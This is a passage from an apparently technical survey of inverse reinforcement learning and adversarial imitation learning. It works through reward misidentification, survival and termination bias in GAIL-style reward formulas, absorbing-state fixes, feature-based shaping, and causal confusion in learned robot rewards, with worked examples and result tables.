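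Their first experiments used three small gridworlds with a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava. The agent could get stuck at the waypoint or in the lava, and its moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner was given everything about the reward except the value of the goal. Some simulated demonstrators discounted future rewards too heavily, and others underestimated how often their moves would go astray.

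If the waypoint is two steps away, the goal is eight, moves always succeed, and each reward continues on every step after arrival, a perfect planner chooses the goal only if its value exceeds 1/γ⁶. This threshold is 1.13 for a discount factor γ of 0.98 and 3.8 for 0.8. An impatient demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.8 therefore stops at the waypoint even though the goal is worth 3. A learner that assumes 0.98 concludes that the goal is worth at most 1.13.

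In the experiments, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with D. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

They also recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then modelled human behaviour for the learner as a mixture of this human policy and a near-optimal one. The more weight the mixture gave to the human policy, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position. In practice, improvements to a human model may not bring it closer to people's actual behaviour so directly.

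Log-concavity can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Taken literally, the condition also fails in their own gridworlds, because an agent stuck in lava behaves the same way whatever the goal is worth. The argument above still holds, because it requires the curvature only on average over the states the demonstrator visits.

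### Demonstrations from a world with different dynamics

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that must act under different dynamics from the expert's, without knowing the expert's dynamics. The standard method looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did and a state-only reward that explains this policy.

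In a simplified version of their example, an agent can try to reach a good state, which gives 1 on every later step, or go to a bad state, which gives −1. The expert always tries, but in its world trying fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state. In the learner's world, trying always works, so to match how often the expert ends up in each state, the learner deliberately goes to the bad state 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 7.2 on average, when it could have earned 9 by always trying.

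Viano and colleagues prove that the loss from such a mismatch is at most

γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

where d is the largest difference between the two worlds' transition probabilities for any state and action, added up over the possible next states. Here d is 0.2 and the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8.

Their robust method adds an opponent during training. With a fixed probability, the opponent takes control for a step and chooses the worst action. If this probability is 10% in the example, the opponent causes all the failures the learner needs to match the expert. The learner's own policy therefore has to try every time, and it earns the full 9 once the opponent is removed.

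Viano and colleagues tested the robust method in four gridworlds and in a grid of coloured objects with a more complicated reward. As the expert's moves became more random than the learner's, the standard method's performance fell, while the robust method performed nearly as well as an agent given the true reward. The robust method sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's moves had little randomness, because it allowed for failures that were not in the data. The comparison used the opponent strength that worked best, which an engineer without the true reward would have to estimate. The robust method's general bound is weaker than the standard method's.

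Their bound is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong dynamics. A state-only reward rules out S'-redistribution, and the bound concerns how well one policy performs in the learner's own world, not how the learned reward ranks every policy.

### What the disagreement is about

The theorems of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate are compatible too, because strong log-concavity rules out shaping. If a parameter in θ raised or lowered a potential at the learner's discount factor, changing it would not affect the model's policy, so there would be no curvature in that direction and c could not be positive. Skalse and Abate's proof about the discount factor relies on such directions. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner infers a single number, the goal's value or the pad's position, so it has no separate potential to get wrong.

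The main disagreement is over which rewards a learner has to consider. Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant when engineers already know the form of the reward and need only a few numbers, while Skalse and Abate's setting is closer to using a large neural network that can represent almost any reward. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems the data don't single out one reward, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, since two tiny rewards can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could produce a catastrophically wrong reward without the user knowing it.

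How much the errors matter also depends on how the reward is used. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips with a model of 360 million parameters. The model improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. A reward that predicts drivers' choices on existing roads can be useful even if it is wrong about their motives. Economists often also need to predict choices under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study that took data on car purchases under Denmark's high tax on new cars and predicted what people would do under a lower one.

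Recent work suggests that some errors about the demonstrator do little harm. Villin and colleagues, whose method chooses environments in which to request demonstrations, prove that a reward learned from a slightly mistaken expert transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour. They assume that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. This assumption holds when the noise level is moderately wrong, because that error only rescales the reward. It generally fails when the discount factor is wrong, because the term that compensates for the error, (γ₁ − γ₂)E[V(s')], changes with the environment.

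*MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of human feedback, includes tests with much larger errors in the noise level. In one, the simulated demonstrator has a β of 0.1 and the model assumes 10. According to Skalse and Abate's results, this kind of error is harmless with unlimited demonstrations. A test that could separate the two sides would instead train a flexible reward model with the wrong discount factor, or on demonstrations from someone with false beliefs, and then check whether the learned reward contained harmful shaping.

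Learners could also try to infer the discount factor along with the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that a learner can identify a reward from two experts with different discount factors, but their result requires the learner to know both factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, and analyses why existing methods are hard to adapt to this case. Learning the whole model of behaviour is harder still. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner preferring simple explanations cannot reliably recover both the reward and the model of behaviour from the same data.

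Data labelled with known rewards can provide the missing information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such data to learn how behaviour relates to rewards. In simulated tasks where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never moved the object. Agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a measure of how close they came to the goal, compared with 0.90 for agents trained on the true reward and 0 or less for methods that imitated the gesture. The method failed mainly where its labelled data didn't cover all the states an agent might explore, and it sometimes inferred rewards there that an agent could exploit without completing the task.

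## The sign of the learned reward: agents that loiter and agents that quit

Many programs that learn a reward from demonstrations stop counting reward when an episode ends, which is equivalent to assuming a reward of 0 on every later step. If every step earns a positive reward, the agent gets less total reward by finishing early, so it tends to loiter, an effect called survival bias. If every step earns a negative reward, finishing prevents further penalties, so the agent tends to quit, if necessary by failing. This is called termination bias. In adversarial methods, the sign of the reward depends largely on the formula that converts the classifier's output into a reward, and it can influence the agent's behavior before the classifier has learned anything.

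### Three formulas for one classifier

There are three common formulas for turning D, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, into a reward. GAIL originally used −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Other programs use log D, which is always negative. AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive if D is above one half and negative if it is below.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
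|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

On every step, −log(1 − D) is at least 1.39 higher than log D, and even a constant difference matters if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Over T steps, adding a constant c to each reward adds

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

to the return. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount. Otherwise, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. The constant is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including the final one, where the potential would have to be 0 for the shaping to be safe.

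Suppose the classifier has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every step, and γ is 0.99. With −log(1 − D), ending the episode after one step is worth 0.69 and never ending it is worth 69.3. With log D, the same choices are worth −0.69 and −69.3. With AIRL's formula, both are worth 0 at first, but an untrained agent's steps are easy to tell from an expert's, so D soon falls and most rewards become negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that agents commonly respond by ending episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

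### A detour that pays

Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state example to show how a positive reward can make the expert's route unattractive. The agent starts in state 1 and can only move to state 2. From there, it can return to state 1 or move to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert reaches the goal in two steps, while an agent that loops back to state 1 once takes four.

Let r₁ be the reward for going from 1 to 2 and r₂ the reward for entering the goal. The expert never steps back, so a well-trained classifier gives that step a D near 0 and a reward near 0. The returns are then

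expert: r₁ + γr₂

looping agent: r₁ + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂

The expert's route is better only if r₁ is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times r₂. With γ = 0.99, r₁ must be less than about 2% of r₂.

The trained classifier produces a very different ratio. Half the expert's steps go from state 1 to state 2, and the other half enter the goal. Of the looping agent's four steps, two go from 1 to 2, one goes back and one enters the goal. Given equal numbers of steps from each source, the ideal classifier outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2 and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 for the step into the goal. So r₁ = −log(1/2) = 0.69 and r₂ = −log(1/3) = 1.10, which makes r₁ about 63% of r₂. (The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms with the same ratio.) The expert's route is worth 1.78, the route with one detour is worth 2.44, and shuttling between states 1 and 2 forever is worth 34.8.

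Retraining the classifier as the agent improves does not solve the problem. Once the agent matches the expert, D is 1/2 for both of the expert's steps, and each earns 0.69. If stepping back still earns about 0, a detour raises the return from 1.38 to 2.05, so the reward pushes the agent away from the policy it has just learned.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) derives a more general threshold. It assumes that the classifier gives a reward of R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. One step from the goal, the agent can collect R by finishing, or it can take a wrong action and then collect R on every second step, which is worth γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. Loitering yields at least as much reward as finishing if γ is at least about 0.618. Engineers normally use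 much higher values. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) found that discount factors of 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all ten tasks it tested.

### Success without demonstrations, and failure with 600

The same bias can help an agent if the task rewards survival. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 for every step and learned nothing from demonstrations. It still scored about 1000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also outscored behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly on the expert's actions. A moderately good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything about the expert's goal.

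Two other experiments used tasks that the agent should finish quickly. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a particular block in as few steps as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and no reward after the episode ended, the agent completely failed to learn from them.

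### Giving the end of the episode a learned reward

Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the unstated zero with a learned reward, in a method they call Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). When an episode ends, the program adds a step into an absorbing state and another from the absorbing state to itself. It does this for both the expert's episodes and the agent's. An extra number in the description of each state is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others. The classifier trains on the added steps along with the rest, so it learns a reward r_a for being in the absorbing state. The return from the last ordinary step is now that step's reward plus

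γr_a/(1 − γ)

because the agent stays in the absorbing state forever. The agent estimates this value through its usual learning updates, since inserting the formula directly made training much less stable.

In the three-state example, suppose the agent has matched the expert, so that every step the expert takes earns 0.69, including those in the absorbing state. Going straight to the goal is now worth 0.69/(1 − 0.99), or about 69.3. A detour replaces one of these rewards with 0, which lowers the return to 68.6. Shuttling forever is still worth 34.8, so the agent no longer gains by delaying.

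With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. AIRL's formula needs the change too, because otherwise its negative rewards can drive the agent to end episodes early. Separately, DAC reuses stored steps from earlier policies, which cut the amount of practice needed by a factor of about ten on average.

Methods without a classifier can have the same problem. IQ-Learn learns action values from demonstrations and calculates the reward for a step as Q(s,a) minus the discounted value of the next state. *LS-IQ* (2023) shows that when IQ-Learn sets the value after an episode ends to 0, its agent doesn't consistently reach the goal. LS-IQ instead includes a value for the absorbing state in the calculation.

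### Rewards of both signs

Jena and colleagues object that DAC's absorbing state does not record how the episode ended. A robot that reaches its goal and one that falls into lava enter the same absorbing state and collect the same rewards there. In the three-state example, a single wrong step reduces the total reward of 69.3 by 0.69, or 1%, so a small error in the learned rewards could hide the difference between success and failure.

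One proposed remedy is a "neutral" reward function, which can be positive or negative and uses AIRL's formula without AIRL's special classifier. The argument for it assumes that the classifier recognises the correct action in every state, giving R for the expert's actions and −R for all others. An agent that loiters then alternates between losses and gains, starting with a loss, and always does worse than one that takes the last step to the goal. An agent that fails deliberately ends with a loss where the expert ends with a gain. But early in training, nearly all of the agent's actions are wrong and earn −R, so quitting can still be its best option.

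Jena and colleagues tested the formulas on five small grid tasks. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The learners had 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. The table shows success rates over 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three training runs.

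| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The always-positive reward failed almost everywhere, and agents trained on it stayed in the environment until time ran out. A constant penalty solved the Empty environment without any demonstrations, because the fastest way to stop the penalty was to reach the goal. It did not solve RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door immediately.

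The neutral reward did best, but its lead over log D on the last three tasks was only about two, five and seven episodes out of 60. The comparison with DAC is also limited, because Jena and colleagues tested their own version, which learned only from the current policy's steps. The expert finishes as soon as possible in all five tasks, so the results don't show how the rewards perform on tasks where an agent must keep going.

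### Diagnostic tasks and a comparison of eight formulas

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a pair of tasks that separate the two biases. Both have three states and last at most ten steps. The agent can alternate between the first two states or move to the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is 1, so the agent should continue as long as possible, and in EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should leave as soon as it can. An agent with a fixed preference for long or short episodes will do well on one task and badly on the other.

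They trained three published implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. A comparison between GAIL and another method on a task with variable episode lengths may therefore depend on whose code the researchers used. (An algorithm that learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour was also unreliable on both tasks, because it ignored endings too.)

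Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. In their main experiment, they trained GAIL's policy with PPO, using five expert episodes per task, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows scores for six of the formulas, where 1 matches the expert.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
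|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| exp D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| −1/D | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The other two formulas, D² and √D, did about as well as D. On Half-Cheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length, all the formulas worked. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends early if the robot falls, the negative formulas and the neutral one failed completely. This is the pattern to expect if the sign of the reward affects learning through episode length.

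But a positive sign was not enough. The reward exp D lies between 1 and 2.72, so the agent gets at least 1 even for a step that looks nothing like the expert's. Wang and Li suspect this damages learning early in training. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, while log D failed with both.

Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers thought. Their choice of tasks more likely explains their results. On the three tasks where the formulas differed most, an agent has to stay upright to score well, so survival bias helps, whereas it ruined performance on the robot-arm and grid tasks.

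A much larger study by Orsini and colleagues, which trained more than 500,000 agents while varying dozens of design choices at once, supports this reading. On five of its ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better there than the other formulas. Adding an absorbing state removed this advantage, and AIRL's formula then did best on every task whose demonstrations came from a trained agent.

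The always-positive formula, −log(1 − D), still did best with human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. The sign can't explain this, because the agent's episodes in those tasks always lasted 200 steps. The human demonstrators chose when to stop, so the agent could not match their behaviour exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the always-positive formula did better because the mismatch it minimises has an upper limit, whereas the one for AIRL's formula can be infinite.

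### Current practice

The simplest safeguard is to give every episode the same length. If a robot falls, for example, the simulation continues with the robot on the ground. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) do this for simulated robots, using 1,000-step episodes. They don't do it for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because fixing the length made performance much worse. AIRL's formula did poorly on these games, and the researchers think its mostly negative rewards led agents to end games early.

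Chirra and colleagues also searched for a better formula by having a language model combine and modify existing ones. They tested 200 candidates on the MinAtar version of *Space Invaders* and selected

0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the classifier's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D). The result always lies between 0 and 1. At x = −2, a value they associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL's formula pays 0.127, or 18% of what it pays at x = 0. The new formula pays 0.002, less than 1% of its value at x = 0, so an agent gains much less by merely surviving. It improved the score on *Space Invaders* by 12.5% over GAIL and also did better on the other MinAtar games. But it never gives a negative reward, so the incentive to prolong an episode remains.

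The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, recommends fixed lengths for another reason: the rule for ending an episode reveals information about the task. In CartPole, an episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A constant reward of 1 is enough to teach an agent the first task, and a constant reward of −1 the second, so an algorithm only has to learn the correct sign. Absorbing states remove the bias towards one sign, but they let every algorithm exploit this information equally. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length.

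Fixing the episode length makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it doesn't make the learned reward safe to use elsewhere. If all training episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward changes no behaviour, so the demonstrations can't determine that constant. A new agent trained with the learned reward may then loiter or quit if its episodes can end early.

When episode length has to vary, engineers can choose the reward's sign to suit the task. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward to improve a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm. In their simulated tasks, success sends the agent into an absorbing state, so positive rewards would encourage it to avoid succeeding. They therefore subtract the largest reward in the demonstrations from every reward and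 cap the results at zero. Every step is then penalized, and the agent can stop the penalties by completing the task. This would be risky if the agent could also end an episode by failing, as in the grid tasks with lava or several doors.

For a drone flying at high speed between obstacles, a crash ends an episode just as reaching the goal does. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) started from the method in *LS-IQ*, with absorbing-state rewards of 2 for the expert's endings and −2 for the learner's. They found that the positive value made training unstable and gave the agent high rewards at the end of an episode even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle. They lowered the 2 to 0 and calculated the value of the absorbing state directly as r_a/(1 − γ), the kind of calculation Kostrikov and colleagues had found less stable. In simulated forests with a goal 60 metres away, the average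 distance flown rose from 40 to 64 metres among sparse trees and from 19 to 40 metres among dense ones. The two versions otherwise had the same network and settings, but Kim and colleagues made both changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Some episodes end for reasons that have nothing to do with the task, such as a time limit or a human supervisor pressing a stop button. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines the second case, in which an agent improves an existing policy while an expert watches and can intervene. In one test, the experimenters set the learned reward to zero everywhere but let each intervention end the episode. Because ending the episode cut off everything else the agent could have gained, it still learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The paper solves this by treating the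 intervention as a truncation. The recording stops, but the training program still counts the estimated value of the next state, as if the episode had continued.

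## Features and embeddings: what the reward function is able to notice

A learned reward can contain only shaping that its inputs let it express. Giving the reward function a short list of features may rule out all shaping, but it may also leave out what the demonstrator cared about. A neural network that takes in camera images leaves out less, but it can express almost any shaping.

### Which shaping fits a list of features

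Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, r(s,a) = w·f(s,a). Two sets of weights, w and w', explain a noisy expert equally well only if

(w' − w)·f(s,a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ and for every state and action. The left side is a weighted sum of the features. Shaping can therefore enter the learned reward only if the right side is also such a sum, or in other words if it lies in the features' span.

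Suppose the reward in the training corridor uses two features, "enters the goal" and "bumps into a wall". Both are 0 for going left or right at S and for going back from L or R, so any shaping built from them must also be 0 for those moves. Going left at S then requires Φ(S) = 0.9Φ(L), and going back from L requires Φ(L) = 0.9Φ(S), so both potentials are 0. The same argument applies to R. These features therefore cannot express any nonzero shaping, and the expert's behaviour determines both weights exactly. If the training program computes the features from what actually happens, the reward still works after the wall moves.

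Adding the features "is at L" and "goes left from S" lets the reward function express the harmful shaping from the earlier example, which adds 1 to both actions at L and subtracts 0.9 from going left at S. Both features are needed because a potential changes the reward both for arriving in a state and for leaving it.

The number of features also matters. With n non-terminal states and k actions, an expert's policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so any set of more than n(k − 1) independent features must allow some shaping. In the corridor this limit is three, so adding the fourth feature made some shaping unavoidable.

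Short lists can admit shaping as well. Rolland and colleagues extended their rank test to rewards of this kind and applied it to the investing firm described earlier, whose true weights on sales, remaining capital and new investment were 1, 1 and −1. The firm's capital follows the equation

k' = (1 − δ)k + ak

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, (1 − δ)k is the remaining capital and ak is the new investment. If the potential is simply k, the shaping is

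γk' − k = (γ − 1/(1 − δ)) × remaining capital + γ × new investment

which lies in the span of the features. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, adding it changes the weights to 1, 0.79 and −0.1. A firm that pays 0.1 per unit of investment would thus behave exactly like one that pays 1. A second expert facing more volatile productivity doesn't help, because the capital equation is the same.

Using a grid of 20 capital levels, Rolland and colleagues nevertheless computed a rank of 803, high enough to identify all three weights. If the grid had followed the capital equation exactly, the rank could not have exceeded 802, so the weights are identifiable only because the grid approximates the equation. The ambiguity would matter to an economist predicting what happens when capital wears out faster. With δ = 0.3, the altered weights give the firm an extra 0.22 per period for each unit of capital it holds,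 so the economist would predict too much investment.

### When the demonstrator's reason is missing

Leaving features out causes the opposite problem. Suppose a robot's owner steers it around carpet, which has a weight of −2. In the training flat, only the bedroom is carpeted. If the feature list includes "in the bedroom" but not "on carpet", the bedroom gets the weight of −2. In a flat with a tiled bedroom and a carpeted hall, the robot avoids the bedroom and drives over the carpet.

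In general, if a missing feature u equals b times a listed feature x throughout the demonstrations, then

w_x x + w_u u = (w_x + b w_u)x

and the listed feature takes on the missing one's weight. The fit to the demonstrations is perfect, so it gives no warning. Adding features makes this error less likely but widens the span, which lets in more shaping.

The missing information can also concern the demonstrator's options or knowledge. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and daily activities, warns that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of unavailable alternatives, congestion and errors in the recorded data. For example, if a street is closed to lorries and the model doesn't include the closure, the learner can explain the absence of lorries only by giving the street a very low reward. A planner who used that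 reward to predict the effect of reopening the street would conclude that lorries would still avoid it.

The state must also include everything that affects the traveller's later decisions. If a parent drives to work by way of a school, the car's position does not reveal that plan. A model given only the position may infer a preference for the roads near the school. Tran and colleagues recommend specifying the available actions and the observation process separately, and using machine learning for the remaining parts of the reward. They note that evidence from real interventions, and from transfer between road networks, is still limited.

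### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

A reward model can use the wrong features even when the right ones are available. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. The researchers generated episodes by adding varying amounts of random action to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label the better episode in each pair. A neural network then learned a reward whose totals over each episode predicted these labels.

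The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, and the test set had 1,770 comparisons between 60 other episodes. Tien and colleagues then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, in the same environment.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
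| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward earned a higher total of that reward than the more successful agent did. On the reaching task, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4. Poor optimisation therefore does not explain the gap.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because the network had learned a small positive weight on speed from the good training episodes, where fast joints were slightly more common. No training episode contained very fast spinning, but the new agent could produce it, and the small weight multiplied by a very large speed outweighed everything else in the reward. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth instead of a lower absolute distance. The agent therefore moved the spoon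 past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

The number of comparisons overstates how much behaviour the network had seen, because 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 episodes can form. The test episodes came from the same kind of noisy expert, so the test could not measure what the network would predict for behaviour that such an expert never produces.

Removing features that the true reward did not use greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the true reward for that task depends on the signed distance. For itch scratching, more data, a larger network and a cleaner feature list all failed. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added a feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the agent found ways to exploit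 the penalty too.

A robot-feeding experiment shows the effect of a missing feature. When the reward model had all the relevant features, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without information about the food in the reward model, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The policy itself did not need this information, since an agent that could not observe the food succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward.

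Unlike potential shaping, these rewards caused harm even in their original environment, where training a new agent on them was enough to produce behaviour not found in the data.

### Hiding the dynamics from the reward

Engineers can also try to remove shaping by restricting the information in a neural network's inputs. A reward computed from a state and an action can contain shaping only if the network predicts the next state, at least implicitly. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) presents DARL, a method that aims to make this prediction impossible while still letting the reward depend on the action, unlike a state-only reward.

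DARL adds two networks to GAIL. One turns the state into a list of numbers, or code, and the other does the same for the action. The classifier receives only these two codes, and a third network predicts the next state from them. Training adjusts the codes to help the classifier, but adds a penalty if the third network assigns a higher probability to the true next state than to next states taken from other steps. The penalty is an estimated upper limit on the mutual information between the codes and the next state, which measures how much one reveals about the other. DARL also averages the rewards from about 100 copies of the classifier saved during training, because the final copy may no longer accurately score the behaviour of an agent that has just started learning.

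Luo and colleagues learned rewards for four simulated robots from eight expert episodes each, then trained new agents under 20 strengths of gravity. They measured how often the total learned reward and total true reward moved in the same direction from one policy update to the next.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
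| Half-Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on DARL's rewards scored about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and often learned faster. On Half-Cheetah, when DARL was run without the information penalty, a new agent could still learn from the resulting reward under normal gravity but learned nothing when gravity changed. This is good evidence that the penalty removes something tied to the old dynamics.

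However, the penalty does not distinguish shaping from the goal. In the training corridor, a code that marks only "forward at L" is enough to represent the goal reward, but it also reveals that the next state is G. For a running robot, current speed is a large part of what the true reward measures and also predicts the next state well. DARL therefore needs the true reward to depend mainly on information that reveals little about the next state, although Luo and colleagues describe it as needing no assumption about the reward.

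This may be why the results depend so heavily on the penalty's weight. Luo and colleagues used 0.0003 for two of the robots, 0.01 for Half-Cheetah and 1 for the ant. An engineer who didn't know the true reward would have no obvious way to choose among these values. When they changed the damping in the joints as well as gravity, an ant trained on DARL's reward did much worse than one that reused GAIL's old policy.

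### Distance to a picture of the goal

When demonstrations are videos, a network must first turn each frame into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on videos of differently shaped agents performing the same task. The training program picks a frame from one video, finds its closest match in another video, and then finds the closest match to that frame in the first video. It penalises the network if the second match isn't near the original frame. Frames that show the same stage of the task therefore get similar embeddings, whatever the agent looks like.

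The reward for each step is then

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current frame, g is the average embedding of the videos' last frames, and κ is a scale. A typical first frame earns about −1 and a frame at the goal about 0.

This reward depends on how close the agent is to the goal at each step, whereas potential shaping would reward the discounted change in closeness. The difference matters when an agent has to move away from the goal to finish. Suppose a robot holds a part at a slight angle, at a scaled distance of 0.1 from the goal, and can finish only by backing off to a distance of 1 and trying again. With γ = 0.99, staying put forever gives a return of −0.1/0.01 = −10. Spending ten steps at a distance of 1 and then reaching the goal gives −9.6, but spending eleven gives −10.5. The best policy therefore leaves the task unfinished if the correction takes more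 than ten steps. If the same distance served as a potential alongside a reward for finishing, backing off would carry no net penalty.

Zakka and colleagues tested their reward on a task in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. New agents learned faster with it than with the other learned rewards, even when the videos showed only agents of other shapes. They also learned at least as fast as with the true reward. Sweeping rarely requires an agent to undo its progress, so the problem above had little chance to arise. Every episode had a fixed length of 50 or 100 steps, so agents could not avoid the negative rewards by ending an episode early.

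Their other examples show how much reward unfinished work earns. In videos of people moving pens into one cup and then another, leaving the pens in the first cup earned about half the reward of finishing. A robot arm that ran into a drawer instead of opening it still received partial reward for approaching it. This partial credit speeds up exploration, but an agent can collect it on every step.

*GORDON* (2026) still uses this form of reward. It computes the distance using a graph of the objects in the scene, and adds a bonus from a goal classifier because distance alone can be ambiguous near the end of a task.

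### Paying for progress instead

Several recent methods reward the change in visual progress. Whether this removes the incentive to stop early depends on the discount factor. If Φ measures progress and the agent receives Φ(s') − Φ(s), this is the wrong-discount problem from earlier with γ₁ = 1. The leftover term is (1 − γ)Φ(s'), so this reward ranks policies the same way as a reward of Φ for every state the agent reaches.

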